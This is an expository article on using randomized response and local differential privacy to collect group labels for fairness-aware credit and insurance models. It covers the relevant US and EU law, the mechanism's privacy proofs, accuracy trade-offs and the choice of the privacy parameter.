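# Randomized response and local differential privacy for group labels in fairness-aware statistical models

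## Why fair models need group labels, and why the labels are hard to get

Randomized response is a survey technique for questions that people may not want to answer. Each respondent gives the true answer with a fixed probability and otherwise gives another answer picked at random, so no one reading a single answer can be sure it is true. Because the survey's designer knows how often answers are false, they can correct for this when estimating totals and averages. Stanley Warner proposed the technique in 1965. Computer scientists later defined this protection precisely as local differential privacy, which limits how much one report can reveal about the person who made it.

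Banks, insurers and other firms use statistical models to decide who gets a loan or what a policy costs. A fairness-aware model is designed not to disadvantage people by sex, race, religion or a similar trait. Building one requires a group label for each person, which records the group that person belongs to. Firms often lack these labels because the law forbids asking or because people do not answer. Fairness researchers have found a new use for randomized response here, since it lets a firm work from labels that are wrong at a known rate.

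### What happens when the model leaves the label out

D is the true label, the group a person belongs to. S is the reported label, the randomized version of D. X is the person's non-sensitive features, such as income and address. Y is the outcome that someone models or decides, such as whether a loan is repaid or the cost of an insurance claim. A hat marks a model's output, so Ŷ is the prediction of Y or the decision based on it. The analyst sees X, Y and S but never D.

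The simplest way to try to make a model fair is to drop the group label and predict Y from X alone. This approach, called fairness through unawareness, fails when other features are proxies for the group label. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) gives the example of zip code, from which one can often infer race.

Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, write the leak as a formula. Let μ(x, d) be the average outcome among people with features x and label d, and let μ(x) be the average among everyone with features x. Then

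μ(x) = Σ_d μ(x, d) · P(D = d | X = x)

The last factor is the probability that a person with features x belongs to group d. A model fitted without D never computes that probability, but the averages it fits depend on it.

Suppose that at one level of income 90% of group A and 80% of group B repay their loans, and that address makes no difference to repayment among people of the same income and group. In a neighbourhood where nine in ten residents belong to A, the model's prediction is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 80% = 89%. It is 81% where one in ten belongs to A. Two members of group A with the same income get scores eight points apart because of who their neighbours are.

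Leaving out the label does no harm if people with the same features have the same average outcome whatever their group. In that case, μ(x, d) does not vary with d, so the group probabilities in the formula do not affect the result. But checking this requires comparing outcomes by group, which takes labels. The remedy that Zhang and colleagues study, the discrimination-free price, also needs labels. It replaces the probabilities in the formula with group shares that do not depend on the person's features, but someone must still estimate μ(x, d) for each group to compute it.

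### Two definitions of a fair decision

Take a lender with 10,000 applicants.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7,000 | 4,200 | 60% |
| B | 3,000 | 1,200 | 40% |
| All | 10,000 | 5,400 | 54% |

Here Ŷ = 1 means that the lender approves the loan. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | D = d) = P(Ŷ = 1) for every group d

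The lender fails this test because its gap, the approval rate in A minus the approval rate in B, is 20 percentage points. A method that works from reported labels should recover this true gap.

Equalized odds takes account of the outcome as well. It requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, D = d) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y) for every group d, and for both y = 1 and y = 0

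With Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay, the true-positive rate is the share of good borrowers whom the lender approves, and the false-positive rate is the share of bad borrowers whom it approves. The two definitions can disagree about the same decisions. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay, and the lender approved exactly those people, its true-positive rate would be 100% and its false-positive rate zero in both groups. The decisions would satisfy equalized odds but leave a 20-point gap in approval rates. Choosing between the definitions for a given decision is a question of values and law that data cannot settle. In practice, the rates need not be exactly equal. Mozannar and colleagues allow a tolerance α, so that a model passes if no group's rate differs from a baseline group's by more than α.

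Every rate in these definitions is conditional on D. Without labels, the lender in the example knows only the bottom row of the table, from which it can infer almost nothing about the gap. Even if it knew the sizes of the two groups, an overall approval rate of 54% would be consistent with approving nobody in B and 77% of A, or everyone in B and 34% of A.

Correcting a model also requires group labels. A builder who wants a classifier with equal approval rates has to compute those rates by group, during or after fitting, to know which way to adjust it. The labels are still needed when the features are statistically independent of the group. As Mozannar and colleagues point out, such features do not guarantee equalized odds, because two groups with the same distribution of features overall can still differ among the people who would repay.

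### Legal limits on asking and using

Some insurance laws restrict what a firm may do with group labels. The EU's Gender Directive (2004/113/EC) prohibits insurers from using gender to set prices. Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169 prohibits unfair discrimination in insurance on grounds that include race, national origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability and gender identity. Zhang and colleagues cite both laws as reasons why insurers often cannot obtain or use these traits. But the Colorado law also gives insurers a reason to want this information, since they need it to check whether their prices discriminate.

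American credit law limits when lenders may ask applicants for group labels. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the regulation's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a lender "shall not inquire" about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, with some exceptions. Lenders must ask about race, ethnicity and sex on many home loans, and some must ask the same of small-business owners. A lender may also ask as part of a self-test of its compliance, provided it tells applicants that they need not answer. Outside such cases, a credit card issuer has no labels to check its decisions against.

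The issuer also could not use a label in its scoring model if it had one. According to the FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a manual for federal bank examiners, a lender may not consider these traits, or a person's refusal to state them, in any aspect of a credit transaction. Age is the only protected trait that lenders may use as a variable in a credit score, and only under certain conditions, according to the version of the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* that took effect on July 21, 2026.

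It is not clear that randomization avoids the ban on asking. An applicant who reports race through a weighted coin flip is still answering a question about race, and none of the exceptions in § 1002.5 concerns randomized answers. Mozannar and colleagues proposed the scheme "ignoring legal feasibility". In American lending, then, its clearest use is where the law already permits the question, as in a self-test.

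In 2020 the same authors wrote that card companies had no right to ask about race, yet had to prove that their decisions did not discriminate. The CFPB has since relaxed the demand for proof. According to its *12 CFR Part 1002*, a final rule of April 22, 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and stated that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability, which is liability for a policy that looks neutral but works against one group and has no legitimate business justification. Treating individual applicants differently because of a protected trait remains illegal.

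The rule is being challenged in court. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued in Washington, D.C., on May 27. The National Urban League and an association of community developers sued in Massachusetts on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) announced for the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Under the rule, home lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and state laws that recognize such claims are unaffected, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). In September, Romero's *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (2026) reported that the industry had asked a federal court to strike down one of those state laws.

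The official supply of group labels is also shrinking. On May 1 the CFPB narrowed its rule on small-business lending data, exempting some kinds of loan and dropping the more detailed categories of race and ethnicity. Lenders have until January 1, 2028 to comply. An American lender outside housing now faces less federal pressure to measure gaps between groups than it did a year ago, but it has about as little freedom as before to collect the labels it would need.

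### Reluctance to answer

Even where asking for group labels is lawful, few people may answer. LinkedIn invites its members in the United States to state their race and ethnicity in a voluntary survey. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company has answers from about 6% of them. The rest may include people who never noticed the survey as well as people unwilling to answer. Because respondents chose to take part, they may differ from other members. The LinkedIn team tried to correct for this statistically. Its corrected estimates got the direction of bias right, but the team could not determine its size with confidence.

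Firms without labels often estimate race from surname and address, which introduces errors at a rate nobody knows in advance. Randomized response addresses people's reluctance to answer by letting them deny whatever they report.

### Who adds the noise

The problem involves the person the label describes, the collector who gathers labels, and the model builder who wants a fair model, though one organization can have more than one of these roles. Zhang and colleagues study an arrangement in which an insurer holds the features and outcomes while a third party holds the reported labels. The insurer sends the third party its outcomes and a transformed version of its features. The third party joins them to the labels, fits a prediction for each group and returns the resulting prices, so the insurer never handles a label. In a simpler variant, the third party gives the insurer the reported labels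 and the insurer fits the model itself.

How much people must trust the collector depends on when the noise is added. Under global differential privacy, people hand over their true labels and the collector adds noise to whatever it publishes, such as a count or a trained model. The true labels remain in a database, where a thief or a curious employee can get at them or a court can order their release. Under local differential privacy, each label is already noisy when the collector receives it, so the database never contains the true labels.

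The local version is less accurate. Suppose the lender only wants to count the applicants in group B, and both schemes use the same privacy parameter ε, which limits how much an output can reveal about one person. Let ε be about 1.1, which for two groups means that each applicant reports the true label three times in four. A trusted collector can publish the count of 3,000 with a typical error of one or two people. With locally randomized reports, the smallest typical error the lender can achieve, after correcting for the false reports, is about 87.

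LinkedIn's system falls between the two. The company applies randomized response to survey answers it already holds, before combining them with other data. The mathematics is the same as in the local version, but members still have to trust LinkedIn with their true answers. Osoba and colleagues also rejected a design that would have stored the randomized answers permanently, because the company would then have held a table of deliberately false race data attached to real members. A firm that collects labels already randomized has to keep such a table for as long as it needs the labels.

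### What a good estimate has to do

An error of 87 people is tolerable because it shrinks relative to the total as more people apply. But if the lender treats the reported labels as true, it counts some members of A in B and some of B in A, which moves the two approval rates toward each other. This error does not shrink with more applicants. With ten million instead of ten thousand, the lender would get a very precise estimate of the gap that was still well below 20 points.

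An estimate is consistent if it approaches the true value as the sample grows. A consistent estimate from a few hundred noisy labels can still be far off. But estimates from noisy labels should be consistent, because otherwise some error could remain however much data is collected. Consistency is achievable here because the noise follows a known rule that the analyst can correct for.

Someone first chooses the rule by which people randomize their labels, and decides how much noise to accept for how much privacy. The analyst then uses the reported labels to measure the gap between groups, and to fit a pricing model or train a classifier that would be consistent for the true labels. These steps depend on knowing the noise rate, so we also need to know what goes wrong when the assumed rate is off, and what results a firm gets if it skips correcting for the noise.

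## How randomized response protects a label

### Warner's spinner

Some people refuse to answer survey questions or lie. Warner argued in *Randomized Response* that pressing them harder has limited use, so the interviewer should ask for less information. His design divides a population into Group A and Group B and estimates the share in A. Each interviewee gets a spinner that points to A with a known probability, say 75%, and otherwise to B. The interviewee spins it out of the interviewer's sight, then says "yes" if it points to his or her own group and "no" if it does not. A "yes" could come from a member of A whose spinner pointed to A or from a member of B whose spinner pointed to B, so it does not prove which group the interviewee is in.

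The number of yeses still depends on the sizes of the groups. If the lender surveyed its 10,000 applicants this way, about 75% of the 7,000 in group A and 25% of the 3,000 in group B would say yes, or about 6,000 in total. The lender can work backwards from this total because about 25% of applicants would say yes if nobody belonged to A, and about 75% would if everybody did. The observed 60% is seven tenths of the way from 25% to 75%, so about 70% of applicants belong to A.

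Warner also described a version in which the spinner points to "true" or "false" and the interviewee states his or her group truthfully or falsely, as the spinner directs. The two versions are mathematically equivalent, and later work mostly uses this second one. Warner thought that people might react to them quite differently, and left the question of which would get more cooperation to experiments.

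The spinner's probability determines how much each person's answer reveals. At 100% the method is an ordinary question, and at 50% the answers carry no information. As the probability falls from 100% to 50%, in Warner's words, "the burden of cooperating passes from the interviewee to the interviewer", who needs a larger sample. Probabilities below 50% are redundant, since someone known to tell the truth 20% of the time is as informative as someone who tells it 80% of the time.

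Randomizing answers can reduce the overall error, despite the added noise, if it stops people from lying. Warner considered a sample of 1,000 from a population with 60% in A, where one in ten members of B would claim to be in A if asked directly. These lies would raise the direct estimate by four percentage points. He compared the two surveys' mean squared errors, which combine bias and random error. When people were to answer truthfully on 70% of spins, the randomized survey's error was 85% of the direct survey's. It was about a fifth at 90%, but 3.4 times as large at 60%. These figures assume that everyone cooperates once the spinner protects them, which is why Warner called the advantages "potential".

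### From coins to a rule for a device

*RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014), which describes a system Google built to collect statistics from its Chrome browser, explains randomized response with coins. In a version for group labels, the applicant flips a fair coin in secret and reports the true label if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the applicant flips again and reports A for heads and B for tails, whatever the true label is. The report is correct 75% of the time, because the first coin lands tails half the time and the second coin matches the true label another quarter of the time.

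The second coin makes reports of both groups deniable. If all applicants whose first coin landed heads reported B instead, only reports of B would be deniable. Members of B would always report B, so anyone who reported A would certainly belong to A.

A phone or a web page can do the same without coins, for any number of groups k:

1. Read the applicant's true label D, the list of k possible labels and the privacy parameter ε.
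2. Compute the keep probability π = e^ε / (k − 1 + e^ε).
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
4. If the number is below π, set the reported label S equal to D. Otherwise, set S to one of the other k − 1 labels, each with the same chance.
5. Store S, send it to the collector, and send the same S if anyone asks again.

The keep probability π is the chance that the reported label equals the true one, and 1 − π is the flip rate. The true label D never leaves the device. Given the true label, the report must be independent of the applicant's features and outcome, as Zhang and colleagues require. If the device kept the labels of rich applicants more often than those of poor ones, a single flip rate would no longer describe the errors.

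### The definition and why the rule meets it

Write Q(s | d) for the probability that a person with true label d reports s. A rule satisfies ε-local differential privacy if

Q(s | d) ≤ e^ε · Q(s | d′)

for every reported label s and every pair of true labels d and d′. No report, in other words, is more than e^ε times as likely under one true label as under another. At ε = 0 the true label has no influence on the report. As ε grows, the limit loosens until the report can simply equal the truth. Some authors state the condition for sets of reports instead of single ones, but with a finite list of labels this amounts to the same thing, because adding up the inequality over the labels in a set gives the inequality for the set.

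The probabilities Q(s | d) form a table called the response matrix. With two groups and a keep probability of 75%, it looks like this:

| True label | Reports A | Reports B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 25% |
| B | 25% | 75% |

To check the definition, compare the entries within each column. A report of B has probability π from a member of B and 1 − π from a member of A, and the column for A holds the same two numbers the other way round. For π of at least a half, the largest ratio in either column is therefore π/(1 − π), and the rule satisfies the definition whenever that ratio is at most e^ε. Setting π/(1 − π) = e^ε and solving for π gives

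π = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

With two groups, the highest keep probability that ε allows is e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If the keep probability is 75%, the ratio of keeping to flipping is 75/25 = 3, so ε = ln 3, about 1.10. The one-coin scheme that always reports B on heads has no finite ε. A member of B never reports A, so the response matrix contains a zero and the ratio in that column is infinite.

The rule for k groups follows from two requirements. Let q be the chance of reporting any particular wrong label. The chances must add up to one, so π + (k − 1)q = 1, and the ratio should be as large as the guarantee allows, so π = e^ε · q. Substituting the second equation into the first gives q(e^ε + k − 1) = 1, and hence

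π = e^ε / (k − 1 + e^ε) and q = 1 / (k − 1 + e^ε)

Each column of the response matrix contains one π and k − 1 copies of q. The ratio of any two entries in a column is e^ε, e^−ε or 1, so the mechanism satisfies ε-local differential privacy.

For a fixed ε, the probability of keeping the true label falls as the number of groups grows. At ε = ln 3, it is 75% with two groups, 60% with three, 43% with five and 25% with ten. With ten groups, three in four reports are false on average, but the true label is still three times as likely to be reported as any particular false label.

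### When no other rule does better

Many rules satisfy the definition for a given ε. With two groups, for example, members of B could report B 60% of the time and members of A could report B 20% of the time. A report of B is then three times as likely from a member of B as from a member of A, and a report of A is twice as likely from a member of A as from a member of B. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (Han and Hashimoto, 2026), which models a private way of marking machine-written text on randomized response, gives the ε of such rules as the logarithm of the larger ratio. Here ε is ln 3 again.

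The lopsided rule is less useful than the symmetric one with the same ε. Under the lopsided rule, the chance of reporting B differs between the groups by 40 percentage points, compared with 50 under the symmetric rule. A lender with symmetric reports could also turn them into lopsided ones by changing a random one in five of the B reports to A, which lowers the chance of a B report from 75% to 60% in one group and from 25% to 20% in the other. The lender can therefore learn at least as much from the symmetric reports as from the lopsided ones.

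Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2014) proved in *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* that, with two groups, every rule that satisfies ε-local differential privacy is equivalent to symmetric randomized response followed by further scrambling that does not use the true label. The symmetric rule is therefore the best at every ε, by any measure of usefulness that scrambling cannot increase. In *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy*, Kairouz, Bonawitz and Ramage (2016) concluded from this that no other rule has a lower worst-case error for estimating the sizes of two groups, however error is measured.

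With three or more groups, the best rule depends on ε. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath measured how much information the reports carry about the true labels and how well an analyst can use the reports to distinguish two hypotheses about the population. By both measures, the k-group rule is optimal when ε is above a threshold that depends on the makeup of the population. Below another threshold, the best rule divides the labels into two sets, and each person reports, with noise, which set contains their label. In simulations with six labels, the k-group rule achieved as little as 10% of the best possible value for distinguishing hypotheses when ε was small, and the two-set rule achieved as little as 25% when ε was large. The better of the two achieved at least 70%.

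The two-report rule would be a poor choice for fairness work, however well it scores. If the groups made up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the population, the most informative split would put the largest and smallest groups together, because that divides the population in half. Members of those two groups would then give each report with the same probability, so no amount of data would reveal a gap in approval rates between them.

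A fairer way to compare rules for group labels is by how well they recover the size of every group. By this measure, Kairouz, Bonawitz and Ramage found that the k-group rule is "order-optimal" when ε is near ln k, meaning that no rule can beat it by more than a constant factor. There, people report their true label roughly half the time. For much smaller ε, the rule needs more data than a method in which each person answers a separate randomized yes-or-no question about every group. Warner had already suggested this method for a survey of income in five classes, and it is also the simplest form of Google's RAPPOR. In Warner's survey, two people in different classes differ in their true answers to two of the five questions, so the privacy loss is twice that of a single answer, and each answer can use only half of ε.

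The k-group rule has the smaller average squared error whenever ε is at least ln(k/2). At ε = ln 3, that covers up to six groups, which is enough for many classifications of race or religion. *Optimal Schemes for Discrete Distribution Estimation under Locally Differential Privacy* (2017) reported that neither method worked well for settings between the extremes. One alternative is subset selection, where each person reports a set of labels that is more likely than chance to include the true one. *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, 2025) gives the best set size as k/(e^ε + 1), rounded to a whole number of at least one. With five groups and ε = ln 3, the best size is one label, which makes subset selection the same as randomized response. With five groups and ε = 0.5, the best size is two.

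Mozannar and colleagues chose randomized response because it is optimal for estimating group sizes, which is always true for two groups and true for several groups if ε is not too small. Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness*, add the practical reason that the report is an ordinary label, so it takes little data to send and the collector can put it into a model without decoding it.

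### What a report reveals about a person

Suppose that all the lender knows about an applicant is that 30% of applicants belong to B. If everyone reports at ε = ln 3, the expected numbers are:

| | Reports A | Reports B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True A | 5,250 | 1,750 | 7,000 |
| True B | 750 | 2,250 | 3,000 |
| All | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

Of the 4,000 applicants who report B, 2,250 belong to B, so a report of B raises the lender's estimate of the probability that an applicant belongs to B from 30% to 56.25%. The applicant can still plausibly say that the device reported the wrong group. A report of A lowers the estimate to 12.5%, since 750 of the 6,000 applicants who report A belong to B.

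The change in percentage points depends on the starting point, but the change in odds does not. The odds that an applicant belongs to B start at 3 to 7. A report of B moves them to 9 to 7, which is three times as high, and a report of A moves them to 1 to 7, which is a third as high. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the report = odds before × Q(s | B) / Q(s | A)

and the definition keeps the last factor between e^−ε and e^ε. A guarantee of ln 3 thus means that one report can at most triple the odds or cut them to a third, whatever they were before. The two-group rule reaches that limit with every report. With more groups, the same limit applies to the odds of any label against any other, and of one label against all the rest together.

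Han and Hashimoto describe this as a limit on the evidence that an output can give about the sensitive fact. The limit doesn't determine how sure an observer will end up, since that also depends on what the observer knew beforehand. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) reviews earlier proofs that link the guarantee to such odds. Some of these assume a strong adversary who already knows everyone else's data. Local noise still protects a label well against such an adversary because each device makes its own random draw. An insider who knew the true labels of the other 9,999 applicants would learn nothing from them about the last applicant's draw.

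### Why a model built on the reports is safe for the label

A lender collects labels in order to compute something from them, perhaps a table of approval rates or a credit model, and might publish the result or share it with a regulator. None of these steps can weaken the guarantee. Let T be any result of the computation, such as a particular set of model coefficients, and hold fixed an applicant's features and outcome and everyone else's data. Then

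P(T | D = d) = Σ_s P(T | S = s) · Q(s | d)

The computation sees the applicant's label only through S, which is why P(T | S = s) does not involve d. Replacing Q(s | d) with the larger quantity e^ε · Q(s | d′) gives

P(T | D = d) ≤ e^ε · Σ_s P(T | S = s) · Q(s | d′) = e^ε · P(T | D = d′)

The result is therefore at most e^ε times as likely under one true label as under another, which is the same guarantee the report had. Zhang et al. and Mozannar et al. both rely on this property when they train models on reported labels. The proof holds for any algorithm, including those invented after the applicants answered.

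Because the noise is already in the data, the lender can also reuse the reports without limit. Erlingsson and colleagues point out that an analyst can use old reports to answer new questions without further loss of privacy. A collector who instead holds the true labels and adds noise to each published result has to track a privacy budget, since every new publication reveals a little more about the labels.

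The argument holds only if the true label does not enter the computation by another route, as it would if the same firm joined the reports to an old file of unrandomized survey answers. The guarantee covers only the label. Applicants' features and outcomes are in the data without noise, so a model could still reveal that someone earns little or once defaulted.

### Repeated reports

If a device draws a new random report each time someone asks, the reports gradually reveal the label. Two independent reports of B have probability π² from a member of B and (1 − π)² from a member of A. The ratio of these probabilities is e^(2ε), or 9 when ε = ln 3. The applicant's odds of belonging to B therefore rise from 3:7 to 27:7, a probability of about 79%. A third report of B raises it to 92%. In general, privacy losses from independent reports about the same label add up, so two reports have a total privacy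 loss of up to 2ε.

Reports that disagree cancel out, but with enough reports the true label still becomes clear. Erlingsson and colleagues consider a person who gives 100 fresh answers, 75 of them "yes". The 25 noes cancel 25 of the yeses, and the remaining 50 yeses multiply the odds that the truth is "yes" by 3⁵⁰. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely to begin with, the chance that the truth is "no" is about 1.4 in 10²⁴. *Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (2022) calls using repeated reports in this way an averaging attack.

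The remedy, known as memoization, is to draw the random report once, store it and give the same answer every time. Repeating an answer reveals nothing new, so the privacy loss stays at ε however often anyone asks. The stored report has to carry over when someone changes devices, because starting again would produce a second independent report. The same problem arises if an applicant gives freshly randomized labels to two lenders that later pool their data.

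A reused answer also creates a smaller risk, since someone could use it to recognize the same person across data sets. Google's system sends a string of bits that could be close to unique, so the browser adds fresh noise to the stored answer before each report. In Google's deployment, this second step kept each bit 75% of the time. If the lender added the same step to its two-group label, a single report would match the truth 62.5% of the time, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.51. Over many reports, an observer would eventually work out the stored answer, and the privacy loss would approach but never exceed ln 3. The lender has little reason to add this step, since it already knows its applicants by name and a one-bit label identifies hardly anyone.

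Memoization works best for labels that do not change. Erlingsson and colleagues describe an extreme case of a changing value, in which people are asked their age in days every day and their noisy answers eventually reveal their birthdays. Most group labels are stable, but a person can change religion or become disabled. If the device then draws and stores a second answer for the new label, a change in the reports reveals that the true label changed, but not the old or new label itself.

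### Several sensitive traits

A lender may want both sex and race. If each has its own randomized report at ε, the two together cost up to 2ε, so a total limit of ε has to cover both. Makhlouf and colleagues compare two ways of staying within the limit. The device can randomize the traits separately and divide ε between them, either evenly or in proportion to the number of categories. Or it can treat every combination of traits as one label and apply the k-group rule to the combination. With two categories of sex, five of race and a total of ε = ln 3, the chances of a correct report are:

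| Method | Sex correct | Race correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, ε divided evenly | 63% | 30% | 19% |
| Separate, ε divided by number of categories | 58% | 35% | 20% |
| Joint, ten combinations | 58% | 33% | 25% |

Joint randomization keeps the combination intact more often than separate randomization, which helps if the lender wants to compare women of one race with men of another. Makhlouf and colleagues object that separate randomization destroys the relationship between the traits. A lender that knows the response matrices can recover that relationship on average, but from noisier data. But under joint randomization, the number of combinations multiplies with each trait. Adding four age bands would make 40 combinations, and the chance of a fully correct report would fall to 7%.

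Randomizing only one trait may not be enough to protect it because, as Makhlouf and colleagues note, an attacker can sometimes reconstruct it from correlated traits. If the lender randomizes ethnicity but records country of birth exactly, many people lose most of the protection.

### Features that already give the label away

Ordinary features can cause the same problem. Suppose that an applicant's surname and address already make it 90% likely that she belongs to B, which is odds of 9 to 1. At ε = ln 3, a report of B raises the odds to 27 to 1, or 96.4%, and a report of A lowers them to 3 to 1, or 75%. The guarantee holds because the odds change by a factor of three, but in either case an observer still has good reason to think she belongs to B. That belief comes from her surname and address, which randomizing the label column leaves unchanged.

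No method can do much better while remaining useful. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) explains that it is impossible to guarantee that an observer will learn nothing about anyone if the observer may have arbitrary outside information. Differential privacy therefore requires that an observer's conclusions be nearly the same whether or not a person's true data went into the result.

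Applicants may not expect that the lender can combine their reported labels with their addresses to estimate each group's share of every neighbourhood, and so train a model that guesses a person's group from their address. The lender could then apply that model to people who never reported a label. This does not violate local differential privacy, because any one applicant's report barely changes the model. But data that people gave so the lender could check for discrimination would have made the lender better at inferring race.

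Limiting who holds which data reduces this risk. In the third-party arrangement that Zhang and colleagues study, the insurer can randomize the features before sending them, which leaves the third party no direct way to look anyone up. This protection depends on the insurer and the third party not combining their files. Contracts and audits have to ensure that, because ε does not affect it.

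## Choosing the privacy parameter

The privacy parameter ε determines how many applicants the lender needs, since smaller, more private values add more noise. For two groups the trade-off looks like this:

| ε | Flip rate | Correction factor 1/(2π − 1)² | Most a report can multiply the odds | Chance that someone who reports B is in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 16.7 | 1.6 | 41% |
| 1 | 27% | 4.7 | 2.7 | 54% |
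| ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 25% | 4.0 | 3 | 56% |
| 2 | 12% | 1.7 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.2 | 20 | 90% |

The last column assumes that 30% of applicants belong to B, as in the lender's case. The correction factor is roughly the number of randomized reports needed to give as much information about group sizes as one true label.

### What the noise costs in accuracy

Let p be the true share of group B, and let q now stand for the share of applicants who report B. Members of B report B with probability π and members of A do so with probability 1 − π, so

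q = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p) = (1 − π) + (2π − 1)p

The lender observes q and solves for p:

p = (q − (1 − π)) / (2π − 1)

At ε = ln 3, 40% of applicants are expected to report B, and (0.40 − 0.25)/0.5 gives back the true 30%.

The observed q is an ordinary sample proportion, so its variance is q(1 − q)/n. Subtracting the constant 1 − π leaves the variance alone, but dividing by 2π − 1 divides it by (2π − 1)². The corrected share therefore has variance

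q(1 − q) / (n(2π − 1)²)

With 10,000 applicants at ε = ln 3, the standard error is 0.98 percentage points, compared with 0.46 if the true labels were used.

The variance splits into two parts because q(1 − q) equals (2π − 1)²p(1 − p) + π(1 − π). The first part becomes p(1 − p)/n, the usual sampling error, which true labels would also have. The second comes from the coin flips alone and amounts to 87 people in the example, the figure given earlier for a count of group B. Wang, Blocki and colleagues (2017) calculate only this second part in *Optimizing Locally Differentially Private Protocols* because they treat the true shares as fixed.

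Comparing the two variances shows how many true labels the 10,000 reports are worth:

| ε | Standard error of B's share | Equivalent number of true labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.03 points | 510 |
| 1 | 1.06 points | 1,860 |
| ln 3 | 0.98 points | 2,190 |
| 2 | 0.63 points | 5,370 |
| 3 | 0.51 points | 7,920 |
| True labels | 0.46 points | 10,000 |

For small ε, 2π − 1 = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) is close to ε/2, so a sample of n people has an effective size of roughly nε²/4. For 10,000 people, that is about 625 at ε = 0.5 and 25 at ε = 0.1. If ε is halved, the lender needs four times as many applicants for the same effective sample size.

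The approximation is best when the groups are about the same size. When one group is small, the reports are worth fewer true labels because false reports from the majority outnumber true reports from the minority. If B made up 5% of applicants instead of 30%, 10,000 reports at ε = 0.5 would be worth about 120 true labels.

### The cost of more groups

Under the k-group rule at ε = 1, an applicant reports the true label 73% of the time with two groups and 35% of the time with six. The correction divides by the difference between the chance of reporting a label when it is true and the chance of reporting it when it is false, which is 46 percentage points with two groups and 22 with six. For a group with 30% of the applicants, the standard error of its estimated share rises from 1.06 points with two groups to 1.78 with six, so the lender would need almost three times as many applicants to get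 the same precision.

When the label is rare, Wang and colleagues' formula for the variance of a corrected count is about

n(k − 2 + e^ε) / (e^ε − 1)²

which grows in proportion to the number of people and almost in proportion to the number of groups. At ε = 1 it comes to 0.92 per person with two groups, 2.3 with six and 11 with 32.

Merging categories makes the reports more informative, but only if the device merges them before it randomizes the label. If the device reports one of two merged categories at ε = 1, a person in a category is 46 percentage points more likely to be reported in it than a person outside it. If the device reports one of six categories and the lender merges the reports later, the difference is 22 points, however the lender combines them.

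Merging also hides differences between the merged groups. A merged category with a 40% approval rate might contain one group at 30% and another at 50%. A lender that later wants the finer categories has to ask for a second report, which reveals more about each applicant.

### Subset selection

When there are many groups, the alternative is subset selection, in which each person reports a set of ω labels. As Ghoukasian and Asoodeh describe it, the device includes the true label with probability ωe^ε/(ωe^ε + k − ω), then fills the remaining places with other labels picked at random.

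With six groups and ε = 1, the best set size is two labels. The reported pair contains the true label 58% of the time and any particular other label 28% of the time. To estimate a group's share, the lender finds the percentage of reports that contain its label, subtracts 28 points and divides by 29 points, the difference between the two rates before rounding. Under the k-group rule the difference was only 22 points. A larger difference makes the estimate more precise, but part of that gain is lost because each report also includes more labels by chance.

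The exact error formula in *Optimal Schemes for Discrete Distribution Estimation under Locally Differential Privacy* allows a fair comparison. For six equal groups:

- At ε = 0.5, pairs cut the expected squared error by a quarter.
- At ε = 1, they cut it by about 7%.
- Above ε of about 1.15, single labels are better, which is ordinary randomized response.

The much larger gains reported in the literature are for much longer lists of labels. The same paper proves a 50% reduction when ε lies between 3.8 and ln(k/9), which requires more than 400 labels. *Mutual Information Optimally Local Private Discrete Distribution Estimation* (2016), which first proposed the method, reported significant gains for ε between ln 2 and ln(k − 1). With six groups, the best set has only one label in the upper part of that range.

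Other methods, including a tuned version of the yes-or-no question about each group, have error that does not grow with the number of groups. Wang and colleagues found that randomized response has lower error than this tuned version whenever the number of groups k is below 3e^ε + 2, which at ε = 1 means up to ten groups. For group labels, then, subset selection is worth using only when ε has to be well below 1 or there are many groups.

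### How much privacy is enough

The lender has a reason to raise ε, because a larger value makes estimates more accurate, but mathematics does not set an upper limit. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues wrote in *Differential Privacy* (2014) that there was no rigorous method for choosing ε. Laud and Pankova, in *Interpreting Epsilon of Differential Privacy in Terms of Advantage in Guessing* (2019), still found no common agreement on what value is small enough. Values in use can be large. Wang and colleagues calculated that the two noise settings in Google's RAPPOR gave stored answers ε values of about 4.4 and 7.8.

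Laud and Pankova relate ε to the advantage an attacker gains in guessing a sensitive attribute. Someone who knows only that 70% of the lender's applicants belong to A can guess A every time and be right 70% of the time. Someone who instead believes each applicant's report is right 75% of the time at ε = ln 3 and 95% of the time at ε = 3. Below ε of about 0.85, even an applicant who reports B is more likely to belong to A, so the best guess is always A and the report gives no advantage.

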